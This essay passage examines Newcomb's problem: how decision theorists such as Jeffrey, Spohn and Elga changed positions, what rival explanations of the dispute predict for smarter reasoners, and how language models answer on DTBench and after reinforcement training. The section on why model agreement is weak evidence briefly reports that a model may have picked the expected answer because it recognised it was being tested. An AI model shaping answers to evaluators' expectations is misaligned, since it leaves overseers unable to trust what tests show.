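Jeffrey models the problem with an urn containing an unknown mixture of tickets marked "1" and "2". The player draws a ticket that settles her choice, and the predictor draws one that settles the forecast. At first the player thinks every mixture equally likely, so her own draw tells her something about the predictor's. The probability of a two-boxing forecast is then 2/3 given that she takes both boxes and 1/3 given that she takes one. As she deliberates, she becomes surer of the mixture and the gap between these probabilities narrows. After about a thousand small steps it falls to 0.001, where EDT is indifferent, and from then on EDT recommends two boxes. Jeffrey sets the pace so that these steps take a minute.

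Jeffrey's argument is close to the tickle defence and fails for the same reason. He grants that if the correlation stays perfect throughout, one-boxing looks better up to the moment of decision, but he found that premise "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". A computer program meets the condition if its predictor has run a copy of its code, and the program still has to output a decision.

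He also complained that the story specifies too many probabilities. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that 99% of the players it expects to take both boxes do so. These figures are consistent only if the player is exactly as likely to take one box as two, so she cannot settle on either choice. The objection is fair against a story that includes all three figures, but EDT needs only the first two, which put no limit on how likely she is to take one box.

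Jeffrey finally held that Newcomb problems are not decisions, which let him return to his evidential formula of 1965. He wrote that, with those problems excluded, the formula is adequate for every decision. Because it recommends taking one box in the original story, the exclusion protects it from the example that had led him to doubt it. His reasons may still be good, but a follower of CDT can fairly ask whether he would have excluded the problem if his theory had handled it better.

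### Spohn's one-boxing causal theory

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn switched from two-boxing to one-boxing. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he says he had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, when he worked out his own version of CDT. He accepted the usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?", that nobody can help it if a predictor rewards irrationality. After more than two decades, the reply began to sound "self-pitying" and simply wrong to him. He still believed CDT, so he set out to show that it recommends one box.

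Spohn works with causal graphs. In the usual graph, arrows run from the player's act and from the forecast to her winnings. No arrow connects the act and the forecast, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn objects that this graph leaves out the player's decision, a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and an intention. He distinguishes the decision from the act of reaching for the boxes. A decision can have effects besides the act, as when a person's face gives away what she is about to do.

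The advice depends on where the decision goes in the causal diagram. In the diagram behind Eells's tickle defence, an unknown earlier factor causes both the forecast and the decision, and the player should take both boxes. In Spohn's diagram, the decision causes both the act and the forecast. Deciding to take one box then helps to put the million in the box, so CDT recommends it.

In Spohn's diagram, the player decides before the predictor makes the forecast, so no arrow runs backward in time. The decision causes both the forecast and the later act. Removing the decision to simplify the diagram requires adding an arrow from the act back to the forecast. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" because it only reflects the decision's effect on both.

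He supports the argument with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a person $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. By noon she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she seems unable to form the intention. Spohn thinks she can form it, and that she should decide before midnight to drink, because the decision earns the money, and then drink without reconsidering.

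Spohn doesn't recommend acting on correlations in general. He would still tell a person with the smoking gene to smoke if she likes it. He would change the advice if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, because a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

Spohn admits a weak point in his account of the boxes. In the toxin puzzle the agent has to decide early, whereas Newcomb's player usually hears of the game only when the boxes are in front of her. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this by deliberating. He points out that people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question.

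A two-boxer can accept that such a commitment would have caused the million to be there and still ask why the player shouldn't also take the $1,000 now that the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. The disagreement then becomes whether a rational person may reconsider once her earlier decision has influenced the prediction, which is close to the dispute over whether to judge acts or dispositions.

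### Elga's confession

Adam Elga still defends CDT, but he has proved that it conflicts with something he finds hard to deny. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021, published in *Analysis* in 2022) builds on two of Ahmed's cases. In both, the player can raise her hand or keep it down, and she thinks a particular deterministic theory, D, more likely than not gives the true laws of nature.

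In the first case, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously raise her hand.

The second case concerns H, the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She greatly wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H is about the past, so she can't affect it, and she does slightly better with her hand down whether or not H is true. This is Newcomb's problem with the truth of H in place of the million dollars, so two-boxers should tell her to keep her hand down.

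Elga shows that no theory of a very broad class gives both answers. These theories value an act by supposing that the player does it and averaging the possible results, with probabilities that depend on the supposition. EDT belongs to the class, and so do the versions of CDT that Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce proposed. The proof can be put as a chain:

1. Suppose she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
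2. In the second case, keeping her hand down has to be better however much more she cares about H than about her hand. So H can't be more probable if she raises it than if she doesn't.
3. Suppose she keeps her hand down. H can then be true only if D is false, so "D is false" is at least as probable as H.
4. So the probability of D, supposing she raises her hand, is no higher than the probability that D is false, supposing she doesn't.
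5. But raising her hand is the better bet in the first case only if it is higher.

Followers of CDT hold fixed whatever the player can't influence, which here includes both the laws of nature and the distant past. If the laws are deterministic, the two together determine what she does, so supposing that she acts differently means giving up one of them. Elga proves that if D is more likely than not, no way of supposing an act keeps the probabilities of both D and H unchanged.

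One way out is to say that a person's choice has some influence over which laws hold. Another is to drop the two-boxer's advice in the second case. Elga also discusses theories that don't work by supposition, and the proposal that the cases are not genuine decisions. Joyce takes a related view, denying that a case like the second is a genuine Newcomb problem. This resembles Jeffrey's last position, even though Joyce is a leading defender of CDT. Elga thinks each route is viable but has its own problems, and writes that the appeal of each premise "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

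Elga lost confidence in causal decision theory, but he still calls himself a causal decision theorist at the end of the paper and doesn't say that he would now take one box. His proof is also less damaging to two-boxers than it may look, because it applies to deterministic laws and not to the original problem.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) replies that a follower of CDT need not reach both answers by supposing each act from the same starting probabilities. She points out that an act's value in CDT can change as the player becomes surer of what she will do. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT against related cases in which the player already knows what her choice will bring. He attributes some of the difficulty to theories of supposition, which CDT borrows.

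### What moved them

Egan accepted causal decision theory and then turned against it because of his own counterexamples. Horgan went from one-boxing to declaring a stalemate, but by 2015 he was arguing for one box again. Elga notes in his play about the electric outlets that Horgan by then preferred an argument without backtracking conditionals.

Jeffrey's first change of mind is the best evidence that the question has an answer. He had invented the theory that the examples counted against, so he had strong reason to resist them. Egan's second change is similar, since the new cases left him with no theory to replace the old one. Jeffrey also accepted counterexamples to his own test. Philosophers who disagree about how many boxes to take can evidently agree that a particular formula is wrong, which would be surprising if no answer about rational choice were better than another.

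New descriptions of the problem have had more effect on how many boxes these theorists would take than new cases and proofs have. Spohn had known the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for decades before it persuaded him, and he learned nothing new about the predictor in that time. He came to favor taking one box by redrawing the causal diagram, and Jeffrey reached his last position by denying that the player has a decision to make. Nozick did respond to new cases, in which the guaranteed sum was $1 or nearly $1,000,000, but they led him to combine causal and evidential decision theory rather than choose between them.

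Spohn's redrawing of the question doesn't support the charge of confusion, because people who understand his version can still disagree. A two-boxer can follow his diagram and deny that it describes a player who first hears of the game in front of the boxes. Spohn's earlier disagreement with one-boxers also wasn't merely about a word, since he now recommends a different act. His case fits the explanations based on control, or on acts and dispositions, much better than the verbal one.

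These philosophers also kept most of their earlier views. Spohn kept the causal rule, and Jeffrey ended with the evidential formula he had started with. Horgan returned to one-boxing after losing confidence in his first argument for it. An expert who can revise a diagram, a weight or the definition of a decision seldom has to abandon the principle she cares about most. That may be why changes of mind don't bring the two camps much closer together.

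Elga thinks that anyone defending either theory should argue for it and also explain why the opposite answer tempts people. Converts are well placed to do this, and some have tried. Spohn thinks the story misleads people by having the agent decide in front of the boxes. Jeffrey thought each step of the story looks sound although the whole is impossible, like Escher's staircase. Their explanations conflict, so having held the other view doesn't guarantee that someone can correctly explain why people hold it.

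Published changes of mind are a biased sample. A philosopher who reverses a view she has defended in print has an obvious paper to write, and a surprising reversal is easier to publish than a small loss of confidence. A student who enters her first seminar as a one-boxer and leaves as a two-boxer usually publishes nothing about it. If most changes happen that early, the famous examples overstate how often people move toward one-boxing and make the reasons look more technical than they usually are. Jeffrey also changed his position several times, so counting changes instead of people would give him too much weight.

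PhilPapers already has part of a better sample, the answers from philosophers who took both its 2009 and 2020 surveys. The organizers could count how many switched from one-boxing to two-boxing and how many switched the other way, then ask both groups what persuaded them.

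## What each explanation predicts about much smarter reasoners

Experts seldom change their answer to Newcomb's problem, and those who do usually keep the principle they care about most. Reasoners much smarter than any human might settle the question, or they might split as people have. The rival explanations for the disagreement predict different outcomes, so the answers of such reasoners would be evidence about which explanation is right.

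Suppose a reasoner makes no mistakes in arithmetic or logic, has read everything published on Newcomb's problem, can follow an argument through thousands of steps, and never runs out of time. It might still not know which of two conflicting judgments to give up.

### The predictions

If the problem is badly posed, much smarter reasoners should find the missing details almost at once, list the versions of the story, agree on the right choice in each, and lose interest. A lasting split over a version with nothing left out, such as the one where a computer program chooses and the predictor has already run a copy of it, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

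If the dispute is about the word "rational", much smarter reasoners should also stop arguing, because they would accept the same facts and use separate terms for the word's two senses. If they stopped using the word and wanted the same money but still took different numbers of boxes, that would count against this explanation.

The prediction is less definite if the split reflects basic intuitions, either about control or about whether to judge acts or dispositions. A reasoner that starts with the causal rule and applies it flawlessly takes both boxes, and one that starts with the evidential rule takes only one. Neither makes a mistake by its own standards. The split could then persist however intelligent the reasoners are, with each one's answer depending on the rule it started with.

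Greater ability could still narrow the split in practice. A follower of CDT has reason to give the theory up for future games, and one that could rewrite its own decision rule would do so. It would then take one box when the forecast was made after the change and both boxes when it was made before. In nearly every later game it would choose as a follower of EDT does, so the two could seem to have converged even though they still disagreed about games forecast before the change.

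Argument could also close the gap completely. Elga's proof showed that CDT conflicts with something its defenders find hard to deny, and a smarter reasoner might find a much worse conflict in one of the starting points. So if reasoners that began with different rules all ended up with the same rule, that would count against the intuition view.

If the sociological explanation is right and one side has much better arguments, reasoners outside the profession should converge on that side, because they have no supervisor to please and no published theory to protect. But if they learned from texts that people wrote, they may agree only because they inherited the bias of those texts. Changing what they read would show which had happened. The explanation would be less plausible if reasoners with no contact with the profession or its writings still divided, as Nozick's friends and students did.

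If there is no fact about which choice is rational, much smarter reasoners should come to agree that there is none, or choose differently without regarding each other as mistaken. This explanation would be hard to defend if they independently converged on one choice and could show what is wrong with the other.

If the disagreement has lasted only because philosophy is slow, a reasoner that could do a thousand years' worth of philosophy in a month should get further in that month than philosophers have since 1969. If many such reasoners did the work and the balance of opinion among them didn't move, slowness would no longer be a good explanation.

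| Explanation | What much abler reasoners should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is badly posed | List the versions, agree on the answer to each, and stop arguing | They split over a version with nothing left out |
| "Rational" is ambiguous | Drop the word and stop arguing | They drop the word and still take different boxes |
| One side judges acts, the other dispositions | Perhaps stay divided, according to the rule each began with | Reasoners that began with different rules end up with the same one |
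| The sides disagree about control | Perhaps stay divided over whether to hold the forecast fixed | An argument that both sides accept settles whether to hold it fixed |
| Training and incentives sustain the split | Converge, or repeat the bias of the texts they learned from | Reasoners with no contact with the profession or its texts still divide |
| There is no fact of the matter | Agree on that, or differ without either being in error | Independent reasoners converge on one answer and can show what is wrong with the other |
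| Philosophy is slow | Agree much sooner than people would | A vast amount of further reasoning leaves the split unchanged |

The two views based on intuition predict that much smarter reasoners will "perhaps stay divided." That rules out very little, so these views would gain little support if it came true. The claim that able reasoners will stop arguing is much easier to refute.

### A worked example with invented numbers

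The numbers in this example are invented. Someone gives four explanations a 25% chance each: confusion (a badly posed problem or an ambiguous word), intuition, sociology, and no fact of the matter. Slowness isn't on the list because it concerns how long agreement will take and is compatible with several of the others. She then learns that every member of a group of much smarter reasoners has picked the same option.

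She estimates how likely that news would be under each explanation. Reasoners who have cleared up a confusion should nearly always agree, so she gives confusion 0.9. She also gives sociology 0.9, because these reasoners have no careers to protect, and intuition 0.7, since reasoners of similar design might share a starting point. If there is no fact of the matter, nothing would lead independent reasoners to the same answer, so she gives that explanation 0.2.

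She multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of the products. For "no fact", the product is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the sum is 0.675, so the updated probability is about 7%.

She then finds out that the reasoners all learned from much the same texts. They would probably have agreed even if neither answer were correct, so she raises the likelihood for "no fact" to 0.8 and recalculates.

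| Explanation | Before | Likelihood, independent reasoners | After | Likelihood, shared training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 25% | 0.9 | 33% | 0.9 | 27% |
| Intuition | 25% | 0.7 | 26% | 0.7 | 21% |
| Sociology | 25% | 0.9 | 33% | 0.9 | 27% |
| No fact | 25% | 0.2 | 7% | 0.8 | 24% |

If the reasoners share training, the same unanimous answer barely changes the probability of "no fact". The figure for intuition matters much less. Someone who expects starting points to vary widely could lower it from 0.7 to 0.3, and "no fact" would still fall to about 9% with independent reasoners.

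Unanimity is equally likely under the confusion and sociology explanations in this example, so to distinguish them she would need to know what the reasoners agreed on. Confusion would become more likely if they all answered that the story describes two games, and sociology would if they all took two boxes in a fully specified version and could explain the one-boxers' error.

Agreement in a bigger group is stronger evidence only if its members reach their answers independently. If there were no fact about which choice is right, and seven reasoners each chose as if by tossing a coin, all seven would agree about one time in 64. If they had all copied their answer from one source, they would agree every time, and their agreement would be no more evidence than a single reasoner's answer.

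### What language models answer

Language models are the only reasoners besides people that we can ask about Newcomb's problem. In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues built a set of questions for them. Some questions test capability, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. Others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do when CDT and EDT give different advice.

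Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarizes the early finding. Models that better understood the rival theories, as measured by the capability questions, also tended to favor EDT in their own choices, which means taking one box. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal post from early 2026, the 2024 study also found that models with greater general ability tended to favor EDT.

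The question set is now a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are attitude questions, which Epoch AI leaves out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

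Anthropic ran its recent models on the questions and found the same link between capability and agreement with EDT. When it let the models use more computation to work out an answer, they also understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

By August 2026, Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Misunderstanding what CDT or EDT recommends can therefore no longer explain much about the best models' choices.

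A model that agrees with EDT on this benchmark may be following FDT instead, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

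In one of the 12 problems, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million. The predictor sends it only if no scandal is coming and the recipient will pay, or if a scandal costing $150 million is coming and the recipient will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because someone who has the letter and pays can be sure there is no scandal. But if scandals happen 1% of the time, a person who always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. A person who always pays loses the same amount to scandals and also pays $100 million the other 99% of the time, for an average loss of $100.5 million. Mythos 5 refused, as FDT and CDT both recommend.

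Other models give similar answers when asked directly. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 samples. In 2025, the blogger jacktlab asked leading models, with web search turned off, whether they would take one box or two, and every one chose one box (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*).

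The informal post from early 2026 repeated the question with four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. The test was small. Two of the models ran on the author's own accounts, where saved preferences could have affected their answers, but anonymous attempts gave about the same results.

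The author then asked whether the answer would change if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% predictor, EDT now favors two boxes:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

FDT gives the same figures. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other four stayed with one box, although Gemini became much less confident. Grok worked out roughly the figures above and recommended one box anyway. The author regards that as the more principled response, but none of the theories that recommend one box in the original problem supports it at 99% accuracy. A model that keeps its answer when its own calculation favors the other one may be repeating a familiar conclusion.

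The models differ much more when they have to act. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other player's decisions were to its own, from 0% to 100%. Lewis had argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem if the players are likely enough to decide alike. Cooperating then corresponds to taking one box.

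When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the similarity score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating by a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven out of ten samples, then less and less at higher scores until it always defected. GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every level.

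The models' written reasoning suggests why. Some, including GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the forecast causally. They saw the other player as a separate decision-maker beyond their control, which makes defection the better act whatever the score. Others treated it evidentially, taking the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and using it to calculate each act's expected payoff. The view that answers depend on starting points fits this range of behavior better than it fits the unanimity on Newcomb's problem. But several of the nine models are small or older, so some of the variation may only reflect limited ability.

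### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

The models lean toward one box, whereas 73% of decision theorists favored two boxes in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. People with more training in philosophy two-box more often, while more capable language models agree more with EDT or FDT. If one answer is correct, at least one of these groups moves away from it as its members learn more.

The simplest explanation is that the two groups read different things. Students of decision theory read journals and books in which CDT is the leading theory. Companies train language models on text from the whole web, including long discussions of Newcomb's problem by members of LessWrong, nine in ten of whom take one box. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, the LessWrong version of jacktlab's post, noticed traces of this in the models' wording. Some models called the predictor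 "Omega", a name common on the forum and rare among philosophers.

The pattern extends beyond decision theory. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers, and their answers tended to match the views of self-described Bayesian rationalists and effective altruists, two groups that overlap heavily with LessWrong's membership. Freeborn mentions training data and companies' instructions to their models as possible causes. If models agree about most of philosophy, their agreement about the boxes is weak evidence about Newcomb's problem in particular.

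Models also recognize the problems. While working on the letter from the predictor, Mythos 5 identified it as a case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, recalled that the paper recommends refusing, and wrote, "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have made this choice partly because it knew it was being tested. If the model was repeating the answer it thought was expected, its choice shows that it knows the literature but adds nothing to the debate.

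Unfamiliar versions of a problem are therefore more informative. All the models that answered the smoking gene problem in the informal post from early 2026 said they would smoke, as CDT and FDT recommend. Cooper, one of the benchmark's creators, later reviewed the questions on which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, departed from EDT. One has the same structure as the smoking problem but a different story, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. The result comes from a single question, but it is what one would expect from a model that knows the standard answer better than the reasoning behind it.

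Cooper's breakdown also shows that the benchmark is a blunt measure. Excluding 16 attitude questions with confounding factors, Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on 17 questions. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same act in 13 of these, which would mean the model departed from both. In one confounded question, described in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. The benchmark counts "no" as the CDT answer, but a committed one-boxer could also answer "no".

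Besides learning from the same texts, models can pick up leanings from one another. Anthropic's training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, included text generated by other models.

None of this proves that shared training produces the agreement. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes an influential claim that language models converge on a few ideas when asked open-ended questions. The original evidence was that different answers to the same question had an average similarity score of about 0.8, where 1 means the numerical summaries a computer makes of two texts are identical. But answers that express different ideas score about 0.7 if they respond to the same question, so a high average may only reflect a shared topic and style. The web also contains the academic case for two boxes, which the models have learned well enough to answer nearly every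 question about CDT correctly.

Anthropic's result on thinking time is harder to attribute to training texts, because it compares each model with itself. A model has read the same texts whether it thinks briefly or at length, yet it agrees with EDT more often after thinking longer. We would expect this if further reasoning favors one-boxing, and it gives the slowness view a little support because the answers move in one direction. But a model that thinks for longer also has more chance to recall what it has read and to consider what its testers expect.

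### Training that changes a model's answer

The research note on Kimi gives more direct evidence that a model's answer depends on its training. The researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score.

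The scoring worked as follows. The model answered the same question 16 times, and each answer earned the average number of points it would get against the other 15. Training then strengthened the answers that beat the group's average and weakened the rest. If a share c of the other answers cooperate, the scores are:

- Cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1
- Defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

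Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever c is, so training pushed the model toward defecting. The scoring rule builds in the dominance argument for taking two boxes. A group that always cooperated would earn 1 point per answer, while a group that always defects earns nothing, so the training also reproduced the result that one-boxers object to.

After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory, although the training never asked about decision theory in the abstract. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's and only two moved the other way. The model agreed that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterward. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it still answered no every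 time.

The researchers designed the training to produce such an effect with few resources, and they doubt that companies train models in exactly this way. But the model didn't get better at philosophy in 70 rounds, and it saw no new arguments. Its opinion about a theory followed from what its training had rewarded, much as the sociological explanation supposes that a philosopher's opinion may follow from what her profession rewards.

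A better test of what able reasoners conclude would be to remove every discussion of Newcomb's problem from the training texts, train several models separately, and then describe the problem to them. If the models still agreed, shared reading about the problem could not be the reason. But they would still have absorbed human ideas about causes and choices from ordinary stories.

A commenter on the informal post from early 2026 suggested that language models take one box because they know that a predictor could run a copy of them. The author replied that models usually run with some randomness, so a copy might answer differently, though the spread of answers would still be predictable. Such a predictor is much more realistic for a program than for a person, and one-boxing may seem more natural to a reasoner that has copies. Someone who holds the intuition view would call this a different starting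 point, and a one-boxer would say that the program understands its situation better.

### Newcomb's problem and checkable mathematics

In 2026 AI systems proved major open results in mathematics, but this does not show that AI will soon settle Newcomb's problem, even though the problem takes only a few sentences to state and involves only simple arithmetic. Mathematics has proof checkers, programs such as Lean that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. These let people agree on whether a proof is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it. Newcomb's problem has no checker that both sides accept.

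The argument that this matters starts with how AI systems learn. Cooper and colleagues explain that training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the result by experiment or proof. A system can learn to write proofs by trying a million of them and learning from those that pass, but it can't learn to solve Newcomb's problem this way until somebody decides which answers pass.

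That decision can settle the answer in advance. The scoring rule in the Kimi experiment rewarded defection because it compared each answer with other answers that it held fixed. A rule that scored each answer as though all 16 were the same would give 1 point for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and would presumably have pushed the model toward cooperating. Anthropic cites a more general argument that reinforcement learning favors CDT, because many of its methods select the acts that cause a high reward. A very able system might therefore defend either one box or two equally well, depending on which rule it was trained with.

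People would also have trouble learning the answer from such a system. A mathematician who can't follow an AI's proof can still run a proof checker on it. If a system far more capable than any philosopher concluded that taking two boxes was correct, a one-boxer couldn't check the answer that way. She would have to judge its arguments herself or trust it, and philosophers are reluctant to accept conclusions on trust.

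One reason to think the missing checker doesn't matter is that mathematicians agreed about most proofs for centuries before anyone wrote a program to check them. The programs made that agreement exact. If decision theorists came to agree about which arguments are good, they could do without a program too.

A checker also verifies only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and decision theory already has theorems that can be checked this way, including Elga's proof and the theorems of Bacon and Nielsen. Able reasoners could produce thousands more, and each would make clearer what a person must give up to keep one-boxing or two-boxing. Mathematicians also disagree about a few questions their axioms leave open, such as the continuum hypothesis, but the rest of mathematics continues.

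Judging arguments one at a time may partly substitute for checking answers. Cooper and colleagues collected 560 short position statements on subjects including decision theory, with 1,461 arguments against them, and had experts rate each argument. Epoch AI describes these as subjects where people often dispute the final answer but can still judge the quality of individual arguments. A model scores well if its ratings match the experts'. Where two or more people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than with the models.

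This substitute has a human bias. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that does well has mostly learned to judge as one researcher does. The ratings are also noisy, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal judgments would score only about 85 out of 100. Experts may agree that an argument is good and still reject its conclusion. A related test in the same project checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. This test can catch a confused reasoner, but followers of CDT and EDT can both pass it.

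The two cases rest on different guesses about what smarter reasoners would find. A theorem can show that a set of premises is inconsistent, but not which premise to drop. If EDT or CDT turned out to contradict something that nobody is willing to give up, everyone could check the proof by computer, and the dispute would end much as a mathematical dispute does. If both theories survived every such test, the smartest reasoners could give people a complete list of each answer's drawbacks, but each person would still have to decide which drawbacks to accept.
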